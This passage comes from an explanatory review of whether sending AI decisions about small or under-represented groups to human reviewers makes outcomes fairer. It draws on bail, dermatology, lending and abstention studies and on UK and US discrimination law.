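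Giving people advice from a fair system can make their decisions less fair. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) analyses what happens when people follow advice in some cases and ignore it in others. Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 60% of minority applicants who would repay and 70% of majority applicants who would. The bank gives her a system that would approve 80% of both. If she follows it only for majority applicants, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Something similar seems to have happened in Virginia, where judges given risk scores were more likely to be lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

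Ge and colleagues prove that a system can't widen the gap, whatever advice people follow, if it meets two conditions. For every type of applicant, it must be at least as generous to the disadvantaged group as the officer was, and no more generous to the advantaged group. Its gap must also be no larger than the officer's. A system that approved 65% of good payers in both groups would qualify. To design such a system, the bank has to know how the officer treats each type of applicant in each group, and it doesn't know this for a tiny minority.

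Explaining the system's recommendations doesn't solve this either. In an experiment described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people saw which words in a biography had led a system to its recommendation. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she", than when it highlighted words relevant to the task, but those overrides were no more accurate.

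### Judges who override an algorithm

Hiring experiments can measure bias, but they rarely show whether an override was right. Bail decisions offer a better test, because researchers can see whether released defendants come to court and avoid another arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

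Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, so a simple comparison of judges with the algorithm would be misleading. Angelova and colleagues get round this by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges largely by chance. They take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score and plot each judge's misconduct rate among those released against the share released. They then extend the line to 100% to estimate how often these defendants would have offended or missed court if judges had released all of them. Repeating this for other risk scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at many release rates. Finally, they compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges don't look unskilled merely for being lenient.

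On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (standard error 14 points). Misconduct among the defendants whom the judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

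The results were similar for defendants of different races. The data don't support the explanation that judges accepted more misconduct for good reasons, such as a concern for racial fairness. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants.

This is strong evidence against giving most reviewers a score and letting them override it. It is weaker evidence about careful human decisions, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Most hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked no questions.

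### Deciding without the score

A defender of the human fallback can point out that most of these results are about people who saw the system's output, and that a loan officer can't defer to a score the bank hides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* measures the effect of recommendations on bail judges, who received explicit ones in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

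Independent judgment may also be more useful. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combining separate human and AI judgments gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. One of its datasets comes from an experiment in which 37 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy, first alone and then with advice. The bank could keep the judgments separate by recording the officer's decision before the officer sees the score. But when the officer and the system disagree about a minority applicant, the bank still has to choose between them without knowing which is more accurate for that minority.

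Hiding the score only helps if people are reasonably fair without it, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found no significant racial preference when participants worked alone. But they also cite a 2004 study in which resumes with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from real employers than those with Black-sounding names. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had preferences about gender and nationality before any software was involved.

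Medicine provides more direct evidence about people whom reviewers rarely see. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors named up to three possible diagnoses from photographs of skin diseases before seeing any suggestion from an AI system. Dermatologists included the right disease 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin. Among primary-care doctors who said most or all of their patients were white, the gap was 7 points.

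A doctor who has treated few dark-skinned patients lacks examples in much the same way as a model trained on few such patients. Sending a case from the model to that doctor still leaves the decision to someone with too little experience of the group. Similarly, a bank's loan officers may never have dealt with a member of the minority group whose applications they review.

The AI system in this experiment was about equally accurate across skin tones, and its suggestions made both dermatologists and primary-care doctors more accurate overall. But primary-care doctors improved less on dark skin, so the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin widened by 5 percentage points. Groh and colleagues suggest that these doctors may not have known which of the system's suggestions they could rule out on dark skin. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists. The doctors saw only photographs,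 though, and would probably do better in person.

### What people believe when they have little evidence

A simple model explains why people may be least fair to the groups they know least. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, consider someone who has a belief about a group's average and then sees the average of k past cases. A perfectly rational person would combine them like this:

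estimate = (σ² × belief + kτ² × observed average) / (σ² + kτ²)

Here σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, and τ² measures how unsure the person is about the initial belief. Suppose a loan officer rates creditworthiness on a scale from 0 to 100 and starts out believing that the minority's average is 10 points lower than it is. If σ is 20 and τ is 10, four cases reduce her error to 5 points on average, and forty reduce it to 0.9.

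The arithmetic is the same as in pooling, except that the officer pulls the estimate towards her own belief instead of towards the average of other groups. If she is prejudiced, the smallest groups suffer most. Real people may also be less rational than this calculation assumes and learn more slowly.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Participants received the average score of similar test-takers. When this average combined men and women, participants estimated that women had done worse than men, although women had done better. When they received separate averages for men and women, the difference disappeared.

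Hiding information from a biased person can preserve the bias. A loan officer who doesn't see the system's score avoids its mistakes but also can't use it to correct her own. The bank could show her the minority's past repayment rate instead, but a rate based on a few borrowers might be badly wrong too.

### Facts that aren't in the file

Human reviewers can also find out things that aren't in any dataset. A loan officer can ask why a payment was late or accept rent receipts from someone who has never had a credit card. Such facts could matter a great deal for an applicant whose life doesn't fit the patterns in the bank's records.

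About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. They used the facts it had in almost the same way as the weaker judges, so they seem to have done better by making good use of facts it didn't have. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

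But extra information made most judges worse. The weaker judges paid too much attention to facts that hardly predicted misconduct, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases. An officer with more time and more facts may only have more chances to make this kind of mistake.

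A bank could try to choose officers who use such facts well. Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation and race didn't predict which judges were good, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones. Past results were a better guide. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points above it. The bank could therefore measure its officers on ordinary loans and send the minority's applications to the best of them.

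Assigning these cases to officers who judge most applicants well is much better than using whoever is free, but it assumes that those officers also judge members of the minority well. The link between accuracy and racial fairness among the bail judges supports this assumption, but only for a broad comparison of white and non-white defendants.

Human reviewers may also know when to ask for help. The primary-care doctors in the skin experiment were 4.4 percentage points more likely to want a dermatologist's opinion when the patient had dark skin, perhaps because they recognized that they were less sure. But dermatologists were less likely to order a biopsy on dark skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can be fatal.

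### Forty cases are too few to judge the officer

Suppose the bank has records of forty good payers from a minority that it didn't use to train its system. The system would refuse four of them, an observed false negative rate of 10%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 23%, so the bank decides it can't trust the system with this group. It gives the same forty files, without the system's scores, to a loan officer, who also refuses four and so has the same error rate and interval.

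The bank could compare the officer and the system directly by looking at the files on which they disagree. If they disagree on eight, the officer would have to be right about all eight to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If each were equally likely to be right, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time, and one at least as uneven as seven to one would happen 7% of the time.

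A trial with new applicants would need many more people. If the officer's false negative rate is 10% and the system's is 20%, the officer and the system would each have to assess about 200 good payers from the minority for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system's rate is 15%, each would have to assess nearly 700.

Real studies have the same difficulty with much larger numbers. The bail judges heard an average of about 610 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues found most of their estimates of individual judges' performance too imprecise to be reliable. In the skin experiment, 296 dermatologists gave 2,660 sets of diagnoses. When the researchers counted all three of a dermatologist's suggestions, the 3-point gap between light and dark skin was not statistically significant.

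So if a lack of evidence of fairness disqualifies the system, it also disqualifies the officer. The bank can still choose between them using evidence from larger groups or one of the moral reasons for holding software to a higher standard. But it can't call the officer's decisions fair just because a person made them.

If the system was trained on few examples from the minority, that is a reason to trust the officer's record on other groups more than the system's. But the reason is weak if she has no experience with the minority either.

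### When the system is much better on average

Human review sacrifices more accuracy as AI improves. Suppose a hospital has a system that correctly diagnoses about 80% of typical emergency cases, while its doctors, working alone, correctly diagnose about 47%. On very hard cases, the figures are 83% and 36%. The system can also ask questions and order tests, so the doctors aren't the only ones who can gather new facts.

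The hospital uses the system for most patients but sends those from a very small group to its doctors. If the system is as accurate for this group as for others, the group gets 33 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 typical cases. The policy helps the group only if the system's accuracy for them is below 47%, assuming the doctors' accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the system either works normally for the group or gets every diagnosis wrong. The hospital should then use doctors for typical cases only if it thinks the chance of complete failure is more than 41%, and for very hard cases only if it thinks the chance is more than 57%. Few hospitals could justify an estimate that high just because a group was missing from the test data.

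A large advantage is also easier to detect. If the system gets eight out of ten cases from the group right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 94%. Ten cases are far too few to show that it serves this group as well as others, but they are some evidence that it does better than doctors who are right 47% of the time. For a patient choosing between the two, this comparison matters more than whether the system serves all groups equally well.

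Human review does much less harm in bail, where the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. If the same difference applied to a group of forty released defendants, there would be about one extra case of misconduct. Among forty emergency patients at the imagined hospital, doctors working alone would make about 13 fewer correct diagnoses than the system. A rule that requires human review for every group below a certain size could therefore be reasonable for bail but very harmful where the system outperforms people by as much as it does at the hospital.

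The hospital could reduce this drawback by letting doctors use the system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones.

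Showing doctors the system's output does more good than harm when the system is usually right. If it is often wrong about a small group, doctors will abandon more of their own right answers and correct fewer of their wrong ones, and the hospital may treat too few patients from the group for anyone to notice. Showing the output reduces the drawbacks of human review but brings back the risk of automation bias.

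### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments compares people with software on a group that is rare in both the system's training data and the reviewers' experience. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a co-author of a 2026 study on grading, who says the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

Researchers could test whether human reviewers decide more fairly than the system by simulating a small group. They would take a large group, remove all but perhaps forty of its members from the system's training data, and recruit reviewers who had rarely dealt with the group. They would keep thousands of the group's cases for testing and assign each at random to the system alone, a reviewer who sees the system's output, a reviewer who doesn't, or a reviewer who doesn't but has time to gather more facts. The same reviewers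 would also decide cases from other groups, so that researchers could see whether their errors affected the unfamiliar group more.

Researchers comparing human reviewers with the system would need to know the right answer in each case, whatever anyone decided. In medicine, they could use patients whose diagnosis a later biopsy had confirmed. In lending, someone would have to lend to every applicant in the trial and wait to see who repaid. The researchers could also include deliberate mistakes to see which ones reviewers catch. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI system. A similar design in lending would show whether loan officers catch mistakes that hurt the minority as often as mistakes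 that help it.

This wouldn't work for a large pretrained model, because researchers can't easily remove a group from what it has already learned. A real minority may also differ from an artificially small group, for example because its members have unusual kinds of income. A second study could therefore combine many real small groups from different banks or hospitals. With fifty groups of forty people each, researchers could send 1,000 cases to the system and 1,000 to reviewers. If one had an error rate of 10% and the other 14%, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results could show whether human decisions are better for small groups on average, but human decisions could still be worse for some of the groups, and forty cases per group would be too few to show which.

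## Whether sending uncertain cases to people widens the gap between groups

Most systems that refer cases to people do so when the system has low confidence in its prediction for the individual case, whatever group the person belongs to. This rule can leave some groups worse off, although it sounds fairer than singling out small groups and a bank can apply it without asking anyone's ethnicity. If the system makes wrong predictions about a minority with high confidence, too few of that minority's cases reach a loan officer. Members of a minority get slower and less predictable decisions than everyone else if the system has low confidence in most of their cases.

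### How abstention works

A system abstains when it withholds its prediction because it is too uncertain. Suppose the bank's system predicts whether each applicant will repay, and gives a probability p that the prediction is right. The bank sets a threshold and sends every case below it to an officer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured confidence as

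confidence = ½ ln( p / (1 − p) )

This is 0 when p is 50%, 1.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 99%. With a threshold of 1, the system abstains whenever p is below about 88%. A higher threshold sends more cases to people. If confident predictions are right more often, the cases that stay with the system should contain fewer errors.

Jones and colleagues checked whether this works for every group. They used five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts: hair colour in photographs, toxicity in online comments, birds pictured against land or water, chest X-rays, and pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed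 yet.

Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but the worst-served group's accuracy often didn't. On the CelebA photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three other datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, when the model abstained on half of all cases, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

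Jones and colleagues compared the real threshold with a benchmark that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The worst-served groups did substantially worse under the real threshold.

### Confident errors

This happened because the worst-served groups had far more than their share of confident but wrong predictions. A threshold removes the least confident predictions first, so these errors remain among the automated decisions. Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time for that group, and worsens it if the model starts out right less than half the time. The proof covers a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve.

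The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a bank's system has learned to predict default from a short credit history. It will refuse recent immigrants with high confidence, including those who would repay. Say it wrongly refuses 10 of 100 good payers from the majority and 30 of 100 from a minority. The bank now sends the 20 least confident cases in each group to officers, who wrongly refuse 20% of good payers from either group. Those cases include 8 of the system's 10 errors in the majority but only 4 of its 30 in the minority. After review, wrong refusals fall from 10 to 6 in the majority and stay at 30 in the minority.

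| Who decides | Majority good payers refused | Minority good payers refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides every case | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Officers decide the 20 least confident cases in each group | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Officers also decide all the minority's other cases | 6 | 20 | 14 |

The gap widens even though the officers are equally good with both groups. Sending them all the minority's cases narrows it, because the system's confidence no longer determines which of those cases they review. This is an advantage of a trigger based on group size, but it depends on how accurately the officers judge the minority's cases. If they wrongly refused 35% of the minority's good payers, the gap in the last row would be 29 points.

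The evidence from Jones and colleagues is limited on this question because they measured accuracy only on the cases that the model kept, not on the final decisions. They also defined each group by the true answer together with the misleading feature, such as patients with fluid but no tube. Such groups isolate the cases where a shortcut fails, whereas an ordinary ethnic minority will usually include a mix of cases.

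They found that a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently performs worst on is a partial remedy. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention then helped the worst-performing group about as much as the random benchmark would. But the developer has to know who belongs to each group during training, and thirty borrowers give the method little data to learn from.

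### Separate rejection rates and disagreeing models

A bank that knows applicants' groups doesn't have to use one threshold for everybody. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the user set what share of each group's applications the system will decide. The bank might choose 90% for the majority and 70% for a minority. For each group, their method then finds a band of scores in which the system abstains and a cutoff for approval outside that band, so that the groups have equal approval rates among the applications the system decides.

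The method can be added to any existing scoring model, and the adjustment requires only applicants' files, not records of who repaid. This is useful for a small group because the bank doesn't have to wait for loans to fall due. In experiments that included the Adult census records, moderate abstention let a model equalize favourable predictions across groups without the usual loss of accuracy.

Equal approval rates among the cases the system decides don't guarantee equal treatment in the cases sent to people. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that people handle those cases accurately and fairly, and warn users not to overlook this assumption. Very small groups are also a problem for the method. If the system approves 70% of thirty minority applicants, the true rate could easily be 16 points higher or lower.

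Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use disagreement between models in place of one model's confidence. They train 101 models, each on a different random resample of the same records, and calculate the chance that two of them agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each outcome. With a minimum of 0.75, the method abstains when 15 or more of the 101 models disagree with the majority. On the COMPAS records, nearly a quarter of defendants got predictions that were close to a coin toss, but this was as common among white defendants as among others.

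In the Adult records, the models disagreed more about men, so the method abstained on men more often. The gap between the false negative rates of men and women fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. Almost 40% of the predictions the method withheld would have been wrong, compared with 8% of those it made. On New York mortgage records, the false negative rate fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino people and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else. The method abstained on these two groups about equally often.

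Cooper and colleagues rarely found that predictions were systematically more arbitrary for one group, and they say that unequal abstention between groups is uncommon in practice. When a model does abstain more often for one group, they think it is arguably better to send those cases elsewhere than to make worse and more arbitrary predictions about that group.

This is good evidence that abstention needn't widen gaps, but it comes from comparing two broad groups at a time. All 101 models learn from the same records. If those records contain almost nothing about a minority, the models may apply the majority's pattern to it and make the same predictions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that models can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

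### How uneven abstention is

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that systems with a confidence threshold abstain most on the smallest groups, because fewer records mean less confidence. They grouped the people in the Adult dataset into cells whose members had identical values for every characteristic. They found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

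When data on a group is thin, their own method looks at the broader groups that a person belongs to instead of abstaining. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both possible predictions. For example, if 100 applicants have identical files and exactly 50 would repay, approving them all and refusing them all are equally indefensible. The method would send far fewer small-group cases to people, but it has the same weakness as pooling, because the broader groups may be a poor guide to the small one.

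Models can abstain at fairly similar rates across some groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that follow students' progress in mathematics. The models abstained on 19–22% of cases for girls, boys and students who gave no gender. The rates differed more by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

A system can also underestimate its uncertainty about some groups. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from about 442,000 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack, with conformal prediction sets that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. With one threshold for everybody, the sets contained the correct answer for only 86% of men and 82% of people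 over 60. Calibrating separately for each group corrected this. However, sets that contain the correct answer more often are usually also inconclusive more often, so the same correction at a bank could send more of a group's cases to human reviewers.

How confidence is measured also affects the gap between groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three large pretrained image classifiers, using measures that included the difference between a model's two highest scores and the highest score alone. On pictures of birds, with the models meant to answer 80% of cases, the two-score difference left the answer rate for the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the highest score alone reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but the overall error rate rose by about 2 points.

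On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, using the highest score alone raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points. With one of the models, it was no better than adding random noise to the first measure, which also evens out abstention. The groups here were birds and backgrounds, not people, but the bank would face the same difficulty. It would have to test each measure on each group, and Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate when the model answers fewer than 25 of that group's cases.

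Uneven abstention could also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would rather not serve.

### What a lopsided pile of cases does to reviewers

Sending people mostly one kind of case may affect how well they decide. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) began by testing three methods for choosing which cases to hand over. On chest X-rays where the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images, methods meant to hand over about 10% of all cases handed over 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

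Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly. Similarly, they were less accurate on non-smooth pictures when most of the pictures were non-smooth. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and so rejected correct answers after a long run of identical ones.

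A loan officer could make the same mistake. If most of the minority applicants in her pile are good payers whom the system doubted, she may start refusing some because she expects to see more defaulters. This is speculative, since the study's participants weren't experts, got no feedback and were judging galaxies rather than loan applicants. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would cost a bank almost nothing.

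### Giving people a set of possible answers

Few studies follow escalated cases to the final decision. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that fairness benchmarks in medical imaging leave out deferral and cooperation with humans.

The most direct evidence comes from Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognizing the emotion in a voice. Some participants had no help, while others saw a conformal prediction set, a list of likely answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. The researchers built these sets either with one threshold for everyone or with a separate threshold for each group, which equalizes coverage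 (how often the sets contain the right answer) across groups.

The table shows how the sets changed the odds of a correct answer. A figure of 1.34 means the odds were 34% higher than without help, and a figure below 1 means they were lower.

| Task | Group | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
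| Photographs | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the size of the sets. To reach 90% coverage for a group that is difficult for the model, the sets must include more possible answers, and longer sets help people less. With the photographs, the difference in average set size between groups grew from 0.75 occupations to 3.16. The figures of 0.91 aren't statistically significant, because the photographs included fewer people from those groups, but the pattern is consistent across the three tasks.

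In lending, a longer prediction set is inconclusive. If the bank equalized coverage across groups, officers might get a usable prediction for most majority applicants but hardly any minority applicants.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the size of the sets instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached the same conclusion from four datasets and advise against setting thresholds by demographic group. To test more methods cheaply, they used language models in place of human participants. The results matched those from people on which method was less fair, but not on how unfair it was, so they are more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating the sizes of the effects. For the voice recordings with separate thresholds, the ratio between the two groups' improvements in odds was 1.28 with people and 1.79 with a language model.

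Equal set sizes also have a drawback. If the bank shortens the sets for a group whose outcomes its system predicts badly, more of those sets will leave out the true outcome, and the officer will then get a clear but wrong prediction.

### Two tracks and the Equality Act

In law, the objection is that an uneven process can itself be discrimination, even if nobody can show that it leads to worse decisions. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, make this argument under UK law, using lending and predictions of reoffending as examples. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

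H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted chance that the applicant will repay. Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0 or 100%. If the threshold is 0.72, the system abstains whenever p is between 20% and 80%.

Entropy is a poor measure of how much the bank knows about a group. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 whether it is based on three past borrowers or ten thousand. A prediction of 95% has an entropy of 0.29, so it stays below the threshold even if the system has no data on anyone from the applicant's group.

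Sargeant and colleagues criticize a scheme in which an officer makes every decision but sees only the predictions that are certain enough. Applicants with uncertain predictions may wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. The officer also loses information, since even an uncertain prediction might have improved the decision. If people from under-represented groups get more uncertain predictions, they face these disadvantages more often than equally creditworthy applicants from the majority.

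The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

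Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a criterion to correspond exactly to the protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to being female, and entropy depends on many other things. They see a much greater risk of indirect discrimination. The threshold applies to everyone, but cases from under-represented groups may exceed it more often, which would put those groups at a disadvantage because human review is slower and less consistent.

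The bank would then have to justify the threshold. Reducing wrongful refusals is a plausible aim, but the bank would need evidence that officers who can't see the prediction make fewer errors. It would also have to explain why it didn't choose a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the system or showing officers the prediction with a warning.

This argument is persuasive where a system is more uncertain about a protected group. The findings on gender in mathematics and on race in the COMPAS records show that this isn't always the case. A claimant would have to establish it for the particular system, which is difficult when the group is tiny. If the bank sends 40% of all applicants to the slower track, eight of a group's ten members would have to be on it for the difference to be statistically significant by Ferrara and colleagues' test, although a court might accept other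 evidence.

### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative, selective friction, in which the officer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag appears beside it when the entropy is above the threshold. Everyone goes through the same process and no information is lost, so the bank would find this easier to defend as proportionate.

The weak point of this design is how officers respond to flags. Suppose the system predicts that a minority applicant will repay a loan but flags the prediction as uncertain. An officer who is prejudiced, or who dislikes uncertainty, then has a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues regard this as the central risk of the design, because the applicant would have done better if the system had decided alone.

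They support this with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most people who override an algorithm do worse than it does. They describe the overrides as lenders' decisions, but the study was about bail judges, so it is weaker evidence about loan officers than they suggest. They also doubt that warnings work in court. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing only if every report carried written warnings, but judges may still stay close to a score once they have seen it.

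Sargeant and colleagues don't claim that friction is always lawful. A bank whose flags led to biased refusals would have to consider better explanations, training, or requiring officers to record their reasons for overriding. They want researchers to test whether flags change override rates differently across groups, and nobody can settle the question without that evidence.

Friction also does not help with errors the system makes with high confidence. If it wrongly predicts with 95% confidence that a recent immigrant will default, no flag appears, and an officer who has learned to look for flags may trust the prediction more because there isn't one.

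### A trigger based on group size

Sargeant and colleagues analyse rules that depend only on the system's uncertainty. Suppose the bank sends applicants to an officer whenever their ethnic group has fewer than 100 past borrowers. The bank has to look at each applicant's ethnicity to apply this rule. Everyone from the minority goes to an officer and nobody from the majority does, which is close to the exact correspondence with ethnicity that entropy lacks. The rule therefore raises the question of direct discrimination.

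A good reason does not justify direct discrimination. Apart from narrow exceptions in the statute, "the law admits of no defence", as the judge Lady Hale put it. Two applicants who differed only in ethnicity would go through different processes, even if the bank could say that it acted because of the missing data, not ethnicity, and that it would treat any other group of that size the same way.

The bank might have a better defence in arguing that human review isn't less favourable treatment. If officers decide as quickly as the system and approve at least as many good payers, minority applicants have little to complain about. The bank can control how quickly officers decide, but with forty good payers it can't prove that they approve at least as many. If human review turned out to be clearly better, majority applicants could complain that they were denied it, since the Act protects them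 too.

The same problem affects other methods that set different thresholds for different groups, including Schreuder and Chzhen's rejection rates. Sargeant and colleagues list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives to abstention, but they don't ask whether such thresholds would themselves be direct discrimination.

The bank could avoid using ethnicity by counting how many past borrowers resemble an applicant in income, occupation and credit history, and escalating the cases with few matches. It could try to justify this neutral rule as proportionate. But the rule would not escalate minority applicants with ordinary files, even though the same facts might predict repayment differently in their group. Having many similar files from the majority doesn't show whether they do.

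The public sector equality duty also requires public authorities to have due regard to eliminating discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the duty applies from when an authority buys a system until it stops using it. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

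An authority may therefore have to investigate how a system treats each group but not be allowed to send only one group's cases to people. It could instead change the process for everyone, for example by having an official check every refusal. If a benefits office refuses 3,000 of 10,000 claims, that means 3,000 checks, compared with at most forty under a rule limited to a group of forty claimants.

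## How existing rules treat groups too small to test

Regulators have mostly dealt with small groups by deciding which of them an audit may leave out or combine. Neither the main US rules on hiring nor the EU's AI Act requires a human to review someone's case when their group is too small to test. The UK's benefits department came closest to such a fallback when it pointed to its human decision-makers after not checking a fraud model for bias against several groups.

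### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to check whether a way of choosing people disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Under the four-fifths rule, the best-known part of the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The employer then usually has to show that its procedure is valid, for example with data linking high scores to good job performance.

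Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 majority applicants and 3 of 8 minority applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so their ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the software had selected one more minority applicant, the ratio would have been 1.0.

With so few people, the rule is often wrong. If the software gave everyone a 50% chance of selection, it would still select three or fewer of the eight minority applicants, and so fail, 36% of the time. If it gave minority applicants only a 30% chance, it would select at least four of them, and so pass, 19% of the time. With 80 minority applicants, each kind of mistake would happen less than 4% of the time.

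Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 80% may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. In the example, the software would have to reject all eight minority applicants for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level on Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts.

This exception protects employers from having to defend a procedure because of a chance result. But it also means that an employer can reject seven out of eight people from a group, while accepting half of everyone else, without the difference counting against it. The Guidelines in effect match the position of Himmelreich and colleagues' optimist, who presumes that a system is acceptable until the data clearly show otherwise.

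Employers can't avoid the rule by keeping no data. If an employer hasn't kept the required records and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact. But this does little to help a very small group. If a group makes up 1% of the local labour force, a company with 50 employees would typically have one member or none, so having none isn't evidence of adverse impact.

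The Guidelines cover informal interviews as well as tests, so an employer that had a manager review minority applicants would be responsible for the manager's selection rates too, and would have only the same eight applicants to judge those rates by.

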